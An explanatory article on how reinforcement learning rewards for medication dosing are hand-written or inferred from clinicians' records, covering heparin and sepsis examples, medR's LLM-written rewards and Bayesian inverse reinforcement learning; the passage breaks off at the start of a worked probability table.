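# Learning reward functions from clinicians' dosing records in medication-dosing reinforcement learning

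## How drug dosing becomes a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that searches for a good sequence of decisions, where each decision affects the situation for the next one. It produces a policy, a rule that maps a situation to an action. A reward function gives a number to each step, and the algorithm tries to make the total as large as possible, so the reward function determines which policies count as good. Drug dosing in hospital fits this description fairly well, because a clinician gives a dose, sees how the patient responds, and adjusts. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 studies from the 2010s that applied reinforcement learning to intensive care, and 16 of them dealt with doses.

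Drug dosing has no built-in score that can serve as the reward, as a game does, so researchers must either write a reward function or estimate one from data, most obviously the doses that clinicians have already given. Researchers disagree about which approach is better, and about whether dosing records can support such an estimate at all.

### A heparin infusion, hour by hour

Heparin is an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting, and intensive-care patients usually receive it as a continuous infusion into a vein. The patient is at risk of a clot if the dose is too low and of bleeding if it is too high. Patients differ widely in their response, so staff track the drug's effect by measuring the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT), the number of seconds a blood sample takes to clot in a laboratory test. *Pharmacology of anticoagulants used in the treatment of venous thromboembolism*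 describes the usual routine. Staff test the aPTT before the infusion and again six hours after it starts, because the drug needs that long to reach a steady level. They then repeat the test every six hours and change the dose according to the hospital's protocol.

An invented patient weighs 80 kg and starts a heparin infusion at 1,440 units an hour. That is 18 units per kilogram per hour, the starting rate at the hospital in *Evaluation of unfractionated heparin therapy for venous thromboembolism using adjusted body weight*. The patient's aPTT before treatment is 30 seconds, and the target is 60 to 100 seconds. At hour 6 the aPTT is 52 seconds, and the clinician raises the rate. At hour 12 it is 74 seconds, and the clinician leaves the rate unchanged. The aPTT stays in range for the rest of the day.

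The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (S, A, P, r, γ), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies* (Lim, Park and Lee, 2024) trained a heparin policy on 1,911 hospital admissions with one-hour time steps, and its setup illustrates each component.

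The state, sₜ, describes the patient at hour t. Lim and colleagues use 16 features, including age, weight, blood pressure, platelet count and creatinine (a marker of kidney function). Oddly, the features include two related clotting tests but not the aPTT, which is used only in the reward. The action, aₜ, is the dose in that hour, grouped into six levels. Level 0 is no heparin, and the other five are ranges divided at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles of the doses clinicians gave. The invented patient's dose might rise from level 3 to level 4 at hour 6.

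The transition probability, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), is the chance of each possible next state given the present state and the dose. Liu and colleagues compare it to a prognosis. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real patient. Some researchers fit a dynamics model, which predicts the patient's next condition from the current one and the dose. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Heparin Dosing* (2023) fits one to the aPTT histories of 25 intensive-care patients. Lim and colleagues instead learn directly from the recorded transitions. Both approaches assume the Markov property, which means that the present state and action contain everything relevant to what comes next. A patient one hour into an infusion and a patient ten hours into it may have the same blood pressure and platelet count, yet they will respond differently to the same dose, so a workable state must also summarise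 the patient's history.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each dose in each state. An analyst can also treat clinicians' dosing as a policy, estimating from records how often they gave each dose to patients in a given condition.

The reward, rₜ, is a score for each hour. Lim and colleagues take their reward formula from an earlier heparin study by Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford (2016). According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019), that study used data from 4,470 patients and aimed to maximise the time each spent in the therapeutic range. The formula gives about +1 when the aPTT is between 60 and 100 seconds and about −1 otherwise. If each test result is assumed to hold until the next, the invented patient's reward is −1 for each of the first twelve hours and +1 for each of the next twelve.

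The discounted return adds these up as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the value Lim and colleagues use, a reward 24 hours away counts 79% as much as an immediate one. The invented patient's return over the day is −1.29 rather than zero because the twelve bad hours came first.

The action value, Q(s, a), is the return that one can expect after giving dose a in state s and following a particular policy from then on. Suppose a higher starting rate would have brought the aPTT into range by hour 6 and kept it there. The return would then have been 9.73. If patients like this one typically responded in that way, the higher starting rate would have an action value about 11 points above the lower one, and a policy that maximises return would choose it. For the best possible policy, action values satisfy a recursive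 equation:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + γ · E[ maxₐ′ Q(sₜ₊₁, a′) ]

The value of the current dose equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best dose at the next step, averaged over the states that might follow. Q-learning, the family of algorithms that Lim and colleagues build on, goes through recorded transitions and repeatedly moves its estimate of the current dose's value towards this sum.

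### Sepsis, low blood pressure and sedation

Much of the dosing literature concerns sepsis, in which the body's disordered response to an infection damages its own organs. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes the core of treatment as correcting low blood pressure and restoring blood flow to the organs. Intravenous fluids do this by adding volume to the circulation, though too much fluid can injure organs. Vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Researchers usually divide the doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions at every step.

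Several measurements recur in the rewards. Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, and *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* counts a value below 65 mm Hg as low. Lactate, a product of metabolism, builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, among other causes, so a rising level is usually a bad sign. The SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds the grades, giving a total from 0 to 24, where higher is worse.

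Propofol is a fast-acting intravenous sedative that can also lower blood pressure. Staff adjust sedatives towards a goal, often stated as a desired level of consciousness, according to *Evaluating and monitoring sedation, arousal, and agitation in the ICU* (2013).

### What the reward changes

The aPTT target depends on the reason for treatment. The protocol in *Comparative Analysis of Anticoagulation Stability in Critically Ill Patients Receiving Argatroban* set a target of 40–60 seconds for some intensive-care patients and 60–80 seconds for others. If we change the invented patient's target to 40–60 seconds and rewrite the reward to match, the reading of 52 seconds at hour 6 earns +1, and the reading of 74 seconds that followed the dose increase earns −1. The better action at hour 6 is now to leave the rate alone, even though the record is the same. The choice of range is also not firmly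 settled. *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions* calls the evidence behind the usual aPTT range relatively weak because no randomised trial has verified it.

The same thing happened when Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, trained policies for fluids and vasopressors on the records of 7,956 sepsis patients. Their baseline reward was the hour-to-hour change in the predicted risk of death within 30 days. They then replaced it with a long-term reward that combined survival time and the SOFA score at the end of the stay, using several weightings of the two. With every weighting, the policy gave high fluid doses more often than it did with the baseline reward, and with one weighting it gave the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time.

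In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled comparison on 25,370 intensive-care stays. They held the algorithm, the network and its settings fixed and varied only the reward: survival alone, a mix of SOFA and lactate, an early-warning score based on vital signs, or a reward learned from discharge summaries. They conclude that the outcome-based rewards were associated with more aggressive treatment than the learned one. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes from how much fluid and vasopressor patients received when their clinicians departed from each policy, but it does show that the policies recommended different treatment.

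Design choices other than the reward also change the recommended doses, so a reader has to weigh the reward's effect against theirs. When Lu and colleagues left past treatment out of the state, which makes the Markov assumption harder to justify, the policy recommended vasopressors at every time step. Retraining with a different random seed also changed the mix of doses, more so under the long-term rewards than under the baseline. Some of the difference they found between rewards may therefore come from unstable training.

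### Learning from stored records

A program learning to play a game can try a move and see what happens. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, note that evaluation would be just as easy in medicine if researchers could treat many patients with a new policy and average the results. Usually they can't. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, explains that most healthcare work learns from historical data because unsafe exploration on patients is unacceptable. Learning a policy from stored records alone is called offline reinforcement learning.

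Learning from dosing records is difficult because they don't show what would have happened at doses nobody gave. The invented patient's chart contains one starting rate and one outcome, so the return of 9.73 under the higher rate is a guess. Q-learning takes the maximum estimated value over all doses, so it favours doses whose values are overestimated, and if the records contain no examples of such a dose, nothing corrects the error. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis policy, trained on a SOFA-based reward, that recommended less treatment for the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues traced this to the data. Clinicians had treated nearly all such patients aggressively and the patients' SOFA scores stayed high, so the data contained low rewards after heavy treatment and almost no examples of what happens without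 it.

The common remedy is to keep the policy near what clinicians did. Lim and colleagues train a second network to predict the clinician's dose and discard any dose whose predicted probability is less than 0.3 times that of the most likely dose. The algorithm then picks the remaining dose with the highest action value. Even with this restriction, their policy chose high heparin doses more often than the clinicians had. Raising the threshold limits how much the reward can affect the choice of dose. As the threshold approaches 1, only the clinicians' most likely dose remains, whatever the reward.

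Most of these studies draw on MIMIC, a public database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Lim and colleagues used MIMIC-III, which covers more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) documents the current release, which covers 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. The curators shift all dates to protect privacy but preserve the intervals within each patient's record, so researchers can still reconstruct events hour by hour. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the contents. Each infusion has a start time, an end time, a rate and an amount. Laboratory results and bedside observations are recorded with the time they apply to, and a separate module holds discharge summaries. Orders and administrations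 are in separate tables and can differ. For example, one patient had two active heparin prescriptions on the same day, one for 1,000 units and one for 1,600 to 3,500.

None of the tables in this documentation records what the prescriber wanted a dose to achieve. The closest is a list of problems from the bedside system, which relates to the care plan and is mostly filled in at nursing shift changes. Discharge summaries give reasons, but they cover the whole hospital stay, and no entry links a sentence to a particular change in infusion rate. Even a charted target such as "aPTT 60 to 80" would leave out how much bleeding risk the clinician would accept to reach it an hour sooner. The database also does not reliably show who decided on a dose, because the caregiver identifier in the intensive-care tables marks the person who documented an event, who may not have carried it out. Researchers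 therefore tend to pool many clinicians into a single demonstrator, the term for whoever's choices the system learns from.

Two checks on a finished policy also rely on these records. Off-policy evaluation uses records of other decision-makers' choices and their outcomes to estimate how a new policy would perform. Action matching is the share of recorded decisions in which the policy picks the dose the clinician gave.

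### Copying doses and inferring goals

Reinforcement learning needs a reward before it can start. Two other methods start with the clinician's behaviour instead, and they are easy to confuse because both learn from the same charts.

| Method | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Recorded conditions and doses, plus a reward function | A policy |
| Imitation learning | Recorded conditions and doses | A policy that copies the demonstrator |
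| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recorded conditions and doses, usually with a dynamics model or some other account of what doses do | A reward function that would explain the doses |

Imitation learning treats dosing as a prediction problem. A model trained on many patients like the invented one learns that clinicians raise the rate when the aPTT is 52 seconds and leave it unchanged when the aPTT is 74. The second network in Lim and colleagues' system is an imitation learner. If clinicians habitually start too low, a model that imitates them accurately will too.

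Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would make the same pattern sensible, for instance one that peaks somewhere between 60 and 100 seconds. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise that reward, and the resulting policy may depart from the clinicians' habits, perhaps by starting at a higher dose. This is the method's main attraction for anyone hoping to improve on current practice. Riachi and colleagues state the strong assumption behind it, that the recorded behaviour is optimal for some hidden reward, and add that the same behaviour may be optimal for many different rewards.

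Researchers have taken three approaches to defining the reward. Most write it by hand, basing it on survival, indicators such as SOFA, or a weighted mix of the two. *medR* (2026) treats these as the standard designs and compares its own with them. Others infer the reward from the doses that clinicians gave. A third group combines these approaches by having people state the outcome they want and using data to set limits on how to pursue it or to supply preferences between one patient's course and another's. Tan and colleagues, for example, draw such preferences from discharge summaries.

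## The case for writing the reward by hand

Researchers who write the reward by hand usually hold that clinicians should decide the goal of treatment and the algorithm should find doses that reach it. In *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*, Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford (2016) write that a heparin dosing tool should reduce the number of adjustments needed to bring a patient to the therapeutic state, and that the clinician should define that state. Clinicians can read the definition in a handwritten reward and object to it. If a clinician thinks a target range of 60 to 100 seconds is too high for a patient with a recent bleed, a programmer can change those two numbers.

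Some numbers in a handwritten reward can also come from clinical recommendations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, which concerns fluids and vasopressors during surgery, the reward drops by 1.75 whenever mean arterial pressure falls below 65 mm Hg or 20% below the patient's baseline. Two expert groups recommend staying above 65 mm Hg, on evidence of moderate quality. A reader can therefore check that threshold and the strength of the evidence for it, but not the 1.75 penalty, which has no such source.

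A written reward also doesn't depend on clinicians having dosed well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) preferred reinforcement learning to copying clinicians because the medical literature leaves it unclear what a good sepsis strategy is, and because it can find good strategies in records of mediocre ones. Nemati and colleagues describe a heparin patient whose clinician gave too much of the drug at first, let the problem worsen until hour 15 and then overcorrected. They could not tell from the records whether poor dosing was deliberate, mistaken or a failure to follow the hospital's guidelines. Anyone who infers goals from those doses has to settle that question.

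A hand-written reward can also give feedback on a dose at the next step, because it can be based on lactate and SOFA, which change within hours. Survival is the goal most people would name, but it is known only at the end of the stay or months later, and the learner must then judge every dose by that single result.

### Three designs, from clotting time to survival

Heparin is the simplest case because one laboratory test comes close to defining success. Nemati and colleagues took up to 48 hours of data from each patient and scored the aPTT by the formula

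rₜ = 2 / (1 + e^(−(aPTTₜ − 60))) − 2 / (1 + e^(−(aPTTₜ − 100))) − 1

The first fraction rises from 0 to 2 as the aPTT passes 60 seconds. The second does the same at 100 seconds and cancels the first. An aPTT of 80 seconds therefore gives a reward of +1, 62 gives 0.76, 60 gives 0 and 58 gives −0.76. At 52 seconds, the invented patient's first result on treatment, the reward is already −0.999. It is almost the same at 30 seconds, before any heparin has worked, and at 150 seconds, where the danger is bleeding. Few clinicians would call those three situations equally bad, but anyone who plots the formula can see the problem and could fix it by letting the penalty keep growing on the bleeding side.

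Sepsis has no such test, so Raghu and colleagues combined two signs of a patient's general condition, the SOFA score and lactate. They divided the records of 17,898 MIMIC-III patients into four-hour windows and scored each move from one window to the next:

r = C₀ · 1[SOFAₜ₊₁ = SOFAₜ and SOFAₜ₊₁ > 0] + C₁ · (SOFAₜ₊₁ − SOFAₜ) + C₂ · tanh(lactateₜ₊₁ − lactateₜ)

The weights are C₀ = −0.025, C₁ = −0.125 and C₂ = −2. The square bracket equals 1 when the SOFA score is unchanged and above zero, and 0 otherwise, so C₀ is a small penalty for persistent organ failure. The second term subtracts 0.125 for each point SOFA rises and adds 0.125 for each point it falls. The third term penalizes a rise in lactate and rewards a fall. Its tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1, which keeps the term between −2 and +2. At the end of the intensive-care stay, the reward is +15 if the patient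 survives and −15 if the patient dies.

A year later, Komorowski, a co-author of that paper, helped design a system that dropped the indicators. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, trained their AI Clinician on 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions to choose fluids and vasopressors. Every step earns 0 except the last, which earns +100 if the patient is alive at 90 days and −100 if not. The discount factor is 0.99 and a patient's record has about 14 four-hour steps on average, so at the first dose the final reward still counts for about 88% of its full value. Even with a reward this simple, the team had to decide which patients it suited. They excluded those from whom clinicians had withdrawn treatment, since the clinicians were no longer choosing doses to help them survive. Peine, Hallawa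 and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, used the same ±100 reward for ventilator settings.

### The same designs in 2025 and 2026

Since then, researchers have changed the algorithms far more than the rewards. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) trains a sepsis policy partly on patient courses generated by a learned simulator, and scores those courses with the SOFA-lactate formula. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds an agent from a large language model. The agent proposes doses, uses a simulator to predict the patient's likely response, and then revises its choice. Its reward is the 2017 formula, with the same three weights and ±15, plus a penalty for breaking treatment guidelines. Tan and colleagues describe the survival and SOFA-lactate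 rewards in their comparison as common in the field.

Other recent designs keep SOFA and adjust it. *TECM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies heparin in patients who developed sepsis after surgery. The reward at each time step is the fall in SOFA, and death carries a penalty of 15. The paper criticizes the score as too coarse. Platelet counts of 102 and 149 both score 1, while a count of 99 scores 2, so a trivial change can alter the reward when a large one does not. The paper therefore replaces the score's steps with smooth curves. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulated environment for testing treatment policies, also smooths the SOFA score and subtracts a penalty for vasopressor use. It keeps lactate out of the reward and monitors it separately as a safety measure. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026)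 has the same arrangement, with a lactate limit of 8.5 mmol/L.

### How much is a fall in lactate worth?

Suppose a patient's SOFA score falls from 8 to 7 over four hours and lactate falls from 3 to 2 mmol/L. Under the 2017 weights, the C₀ term is zero because SOFA changed. The SOFA term is −0.125 × (−1) = 0.125, and the lactate term is −2 × tanh(−1) = 1.52. The reward is about 1.65, and the lactate change contributes about twelve times as much as the SOFA change. Even a fall in lactate of 0.1 mmol/L would add 0.20, more than a one-point fall in SOFA.

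Raghu and colleagues report that they experimented with several sets of weights. They say they chose theirs, and the tanh, so that the intermediate rewards would not outweigh the ±15 at the end. That limits the overall size of the terms but doesn't explain the twelve-to-one ratio between them. Xu and colleagues describe the weights in their version as constants that clinicians set in advance, which doesn't explain why the clinicians chose those values. Wang and colleagues give lactate no weight in the reward.

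Because tanh flattens large changes, the formula also has the side effect of penalizing a sudden rise in lactate less than it rewards a gradual fall of the same size. If lactate jumps by 4 mmol/L in one window and then falls by 1 in each of the next four, the patient is back at the starting value, but the lactate terms add up to −2.00 + 4 × 1.52, or about +4.09 before discounting. That is more than a quarter of the reward for survival. Potential-based shaping avoids this by rewarding only the change in a single overall health score.

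So critics are largely right that the weights in this formula are arbitrary. Defenders can reply that anyone can vary written weights and see what happens. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, did this for ventilator settings in 1,118 intensive-care admissions for covid-19. Their reward had an intermediate part based on gas exchange and a final part based on mortality, length of stay and discharge destination. They trained models under six weightings of the two parts, from 0.25 to 8, and then scored each policy under the other five. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well in a first evaluation, but 44% of those did poorly once the weighting changed. A designer who doesn't know the right weighting can still keep the policies that do well under every weighting tested. The method doesn't test the choice of indicators, because it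 assumes that each part of the reward is clinically desirable in isolation.

Clinicians' doses can also influence a handwritten reward when designers choose between candidates. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* used a reward that combined the penalty for low pressure with ±15 according to whether the patient developed kidney injury within three days of surgery. It also tested a version with +3 for normal pressure, −3 for abnormal pressure and −3 for sudden changes, but rejected it because its doses resembled the physicians' less closely and higher returns went with more kidney injury. Checking returns against kidney injury tests the reward against outcomes, whereas preferring the reward whose doses look more like the physicians' treats the recorded doses as evidence about which reward is right. Inverse reinforcement learning does the latter more systematically.

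### Indicators that stand in for survival

Treatment can improve a patient's measurements without improving their chance of survival. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, where they defend their survival-only reward against critics who had stressed the short-term goal of avoiding low blood pressure. They point to randomised trials that found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets in sepsis, and cite evidence that treatment aimed at better blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation can worsen long-term survival. They add that experienced clinicians often remind junior colleagues that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best strategy. The heparin reward is open to the same doubt, because the evidence for the usual aPTT range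 is weak.

*medR* makes the opposite complaint about survival. A robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment, so a policy trained on survival alone learns partly from luck. Its survival baseline counts deaths only up to discharge from intensive care, on the argument that a death 60 days after the patient has left can't be attributed to the dosing policy. The researchers also added up conventional physiological rewards over each patient's stay and found that the totals tracked mortality poorly. They warn that a rule such as +1 for a mean blood pressure between 70 and 80 mm Hg encourages a policy to raise blood pressure for its own sake. Several of the same researchers had used such a rule for ventilation in *medDreamer*.

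Combining the two kinds of reward, as Raghu and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise. Survival stays the main goal, and the indicators supply feedback in the meantime. But the designer has to decide how much a change in lactate should count relative to survival. In the 2017 formula, the rewards for survival and death differ by 30 points, about the same as the total reward for twenty separate 1 mmol/L falls in lactate.

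### When the score contains the drug

SOFA has a more specific defect as a reward for vasopressor dosing, because its cardiovascular score depends on the vasopressor dose. In the standard scoring, a mean arterial pressure below 70 mm Hg without vasopressors scores 1. Any norepinephrine scores at least 3, and a rate above 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute scores 4. The smoothed version by Liu, Li and colleagues still uses the doses of four such drugs.

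If a clinician stops a patient's low dose of norepinephrine and the patient's blood pressure falls to 50 mm Hg, the cardiovascular score drops from 3 to 1. The SOFA term in the 2017 formula, if computed from current values, then adds 0.25 to the reward. Starting the drug in a patient with low pressure subtracts 0.25, even if the pressure recovers. The reward therefore partly scores the treatment rather than the patient's condition, which it is supposed to measure, and it favours giving less of the drug.

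Counting vasopressor use in a severity score makes sense when an observer uses the score to describe patients, because needing a vasopressor is itself a sign of severe illness. It makes less sense when an algorithm chooses the dose to improve the score. The lactate term offers some protection. In the example, a rise in lactate of 0.13 mmol/L would cancel the gain, so the lopsided weighting is useful here, whatever the reason for it.

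The separate vasopressor penalty that Wang and colleagues use is easier to defend because readers can see it and dispute its size. *medR* supports such penalties because, without them, intensive treatment under a policy can mask a patient's decline. Heparin poses a different problem. A SOFA reward doesn't score the heparin dose itself, but it credits that dose whenever somebody lowers the norepinephrine.

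### A new reward for every drug

The aPTT formula is not meant to work for norepinephrine. Wang and colleagues treat the reward in *MedGym* as specific to one application, and their second task, acute low blood pressure, has a reward centred on mean arterial pressure. Even a single drug can need more than one reward. Nemati and colleagues' formula is designed for full anticoagulation. Liu, Li and colleagues study heparin to protect organs in sepsis, and their highest dose level begins at 3.5 units per kilogram per hour, about a fifth of the invented patient's starting rate. When that patient's aPTT rises from 52 to 74 seconds, the aPTT formula goes from its minimum to its maximum, while the SOFA reward stays at zero unless an organ score changes.

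Much of this is appropriate, since treatments with different goals should have different rewards. But each new reward takes expert labour, and according to *medR*, no guidelines exist for designing one well. *medR*, for example, could not reuse another group's ventilation reward, based on ventilator-free days, because it gave too little feedback on *medR*'s own patients to train a policy.

Their answer, and the strongest recent reply to the objection, is to have a large language model write the reward. The product still belongs with hand-written rewards, because it is a short program whose indicators and numbers people can read, and nobody estimates it from clinicians' doses. The process starts with summary statistics for each variable, such as how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and with treatment. The model picks the most important variables several times over,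 a majority vote settles the list, and clinicians check it. The model then writes a set of candidate rewards of the form

r = γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) − λC(aₜ)

Here Φ is a health score, C is a penalty that rises with the dose, and λ is the weight on that penalty. The health score adds up how close each indicator is to its healthy range, gives less weight to old measurements, and shrinks as the stay goes on. In the sample reward for sepsis, the indicators are SOFA, lactate, base excess (a measure of acid in the blood), urine output, heart rate, and mean blood pressure, which has a target of 75 mm Hg.

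Finally, the pipeline runs each candidate on recorded patients and measures how well the total reward correlates with patients' outcomes, the freshness of the data, and improvement achieved at low doses. It then selects the candidate that best balances the three.

The researchers tested the method on fluids and vasopressors for 7,501 sepsis patients, ventilator settings for 2,168 patients, and the intensity of continuous dialysis for 857 patients. Each group came from a different database. They compared the method with conventional rewards based on survival (±100), on physiology, and on both. The table gives the estimated value of each policy by weighted importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation that gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembled the policy's. Higher values are better.

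| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' own treatment) | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Survival only | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
| Physiology only | −13.12 | −24.97 | −38.97 |
| Survival and physiology | −17.73 | −24.30 | −35.57 |
| *medR*, written by GPT-4 | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

In the paper's headline result, *medR* improves on clinicians' scores by 77%, 67% and 60% in the three tasks, while the best conventional reward in each task improves on them by 76%, 57% and 60%. *medR* is clearly ahead only in ventilation, where its 95% confidence interval runs from −20.77 to −17.13, against −25.59 to −23.20 for the best conventional reward. The intervals overlap in sepsis and dialysis. When the smaller model GPT-OSS-20B wrote the dialysis reward, the score was −39.49, worse than all three conventional designs.

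The scale is itself a reward, which a third language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote for the purpose. *medR* is therefore not scored with its own formula, but the scale may still favour the kind of reward that language models tend to write. If the DeepSeek-R1 reward mostly scores physiology, that would also partly explain why rewarding survival alone did poorly in sepsis.

On these numbers, automation makes it easier to write a reward for a new treatment and roughly matches what experts produce. It does less to answer the older objections. Under the instructions, the model should leave out variables that are proxies for treatment, yet the sample sepsis reward includes both SOFA and mean blood pressure. The outcome measure that helps select the winning candidate gives a patient 1 point for surviving and up to 1 more for the share of time that SOFA stays near its starting value. By the formula as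 printed, a patient who dies with a steady score gets as much as a survivor whose score quickly moves away from its starting value, even if the change is an improvement. The sample reward also subtracts 0.5 for the highest dose of both drugs together. That figure comes from a scale factor of 0.25, which, according to a comment in the code, came from an earlier candidate that did well on the low-dose measure. A clinician can easily find the 0.25 in the listing, but the listing gives no clinical reason for it.

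## The case for inferring the reward from doses given, and how it is done

Clinicians balance competing aims each time they set a dose. Researchers who infer the reward therefore treat the recorded doses as evidence about the weight given to each aim, which designers of hand-written rewards struggle to justify.

Two patients on heparin may both have an aPTT of 52 seconds, yet a clinician may raise one infusion and leave the other alone because the second patient had surgery yesterday, has few platelets or also takes aspirin. The 2016 aPTT formula gives both patients the same reward. *OMG-RL* (2024) infers a heparin reward from records because clinicians consider a broader range of factors than the aPTT.

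Clinicians can list the factors missing from a reward more easily than they can weigh them. Most could say that a serious bleed is worse than a slow start, but few could say how many hours below the target range are as bad as a 1% higher chance of a bleed. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered this kind of task, which people can perform well but struggle to describe in terms of how they trade one aim against another. Different experts may also give different answers. Chadi and Mousannif, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications*, point out that a manually specified reward depends on the personal experience of the clinician who helped write it. Yu, Ren and Liu (2019), in *Deep inverse reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment*, found considerable inconsistency between sepsis studies' reward formulas and attributed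 it to the poor understanding of the disease.

Another reason to infer the reward is that it can transfer to new settings. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward function generally the most succinct, robust and transferable representation of a task, because an algorithm can compute a new policy from it when the environment changes. Suppose a hospital starts treating patients who are unusually sensitive to heparin. A copied rule that raises the rate by a fixed amount at 52 seconds will push many of them above the range. The goal of staying in range without bleeding still applies, and an algorithm could use it to work out a smaller increase if it also knew how the new patients respond to heparin.

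### The first algorithms

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards would make an observed policy optimal. Because there are many, they suggested choosing the one under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. Abbeel and Ng set a more modest goal. Their algorithm may not recover the expert's reward, but it produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under that reward.

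This works because the reward is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the features are hours in range, hours above range and number of rate changes. A policy that matches the clinicians' average totals on all three earns the same reward on average, whatever the weights are. The algorithm can therefore match the totals without knowing the weights. That is enough to imitate clinicians, but improving on them or learning what they value still requires the weights.

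### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir replaced the search for a single reward with a probability for every candidate. Their method begins with a likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded doses if the clinician were pursuing a candidate reward R. It treats the clinician as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that better doses are more likely than worse ones but no dose is impossible:

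P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q\*(s, a; R)) / Σₐ′ exp(α Q\*(s, a′; R))

Q\* is the action value under the best policy for R, and the sum in the denominator runs over the doses available in state s. α describes how reliably the clinician picks the better dose. At α = 0 all doses are equally likely, and as α grows the best one becomes almost certain. The method also assumes that the clinician's policy stays the same over time, so the likelihood of a record is the product of the likelihoods of its choices.

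The prior, P(R), expresses what the analyst believes before looking at any doses. It may be uniform, or it may concentrate near zero if most states probably carry little reward. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives the posterior:

P(R | doses) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

In clinical work, the reward R is often a short list of weights on chosen indicators. Riachi and colleagues describe a study of ventilation and sedation that used seven weights, each with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The researchers had already chosen the indicators and learned only the weights from the data. With a reward of this kind, if nobody includes bleeding among the indicators, no amount of data will give it a weight.

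Even seven weights allow far too many combinations to check one by one, so Ramachandran and Amir take samples. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward and repeatedly proposes a small change, which it accepts if the posterior probability rises. If the probability falls to, say, 40% of its previous value, the algorithm has a 40% chance of accepting the change. Over many steps, the distribution of the rewards it visits comes to approximate the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the single policy with the smallest average loss over the posterior is the optimal policy for the mean reward.

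Finding the action values for each new candidate reward takes the most computation. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler whose steps need much less computation. It also works when states are continuous, as blood pressure and laboratory results are.

### Two rewards and three choices

Consider three invented patients, each with an aPTT of 52 seconds six hours into an infusion. The clinician can raise the rate or leave it. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only the next test matters and that a dynamics model gives these chances for its result:

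| Choice | Below range | In range | Above range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the rate | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Leave it | 55% | 40% | 5% |

Reward A gives +1 for a result in range and −1 for any other result, much like the 2016 formula. Reward B is the same except that it gives −7 for a result above the range, because of the bleeding risk.

Under reward A, raising the rate is worth 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.4, and leaving it unchanged is worth 0.4 − 0.55 − 0.05 = −0.2. Under reward B, raising it is worth 0.7 − 0.1 − 1.4 = −0.8, and leaving it unchanged is worth 0.4 − 0.55 − 0.35 = −0.5. With α = 2, a clinician pursuing A would raise the rate 77% of the time, and one pursuing B would raise it 35% of the time.

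The records show that clinicians left the rate alone for the first two patients and raised it for the third. If A and B start out equally probable, the probabilities change as follows:

| Recorded choice | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 50% | 50% |
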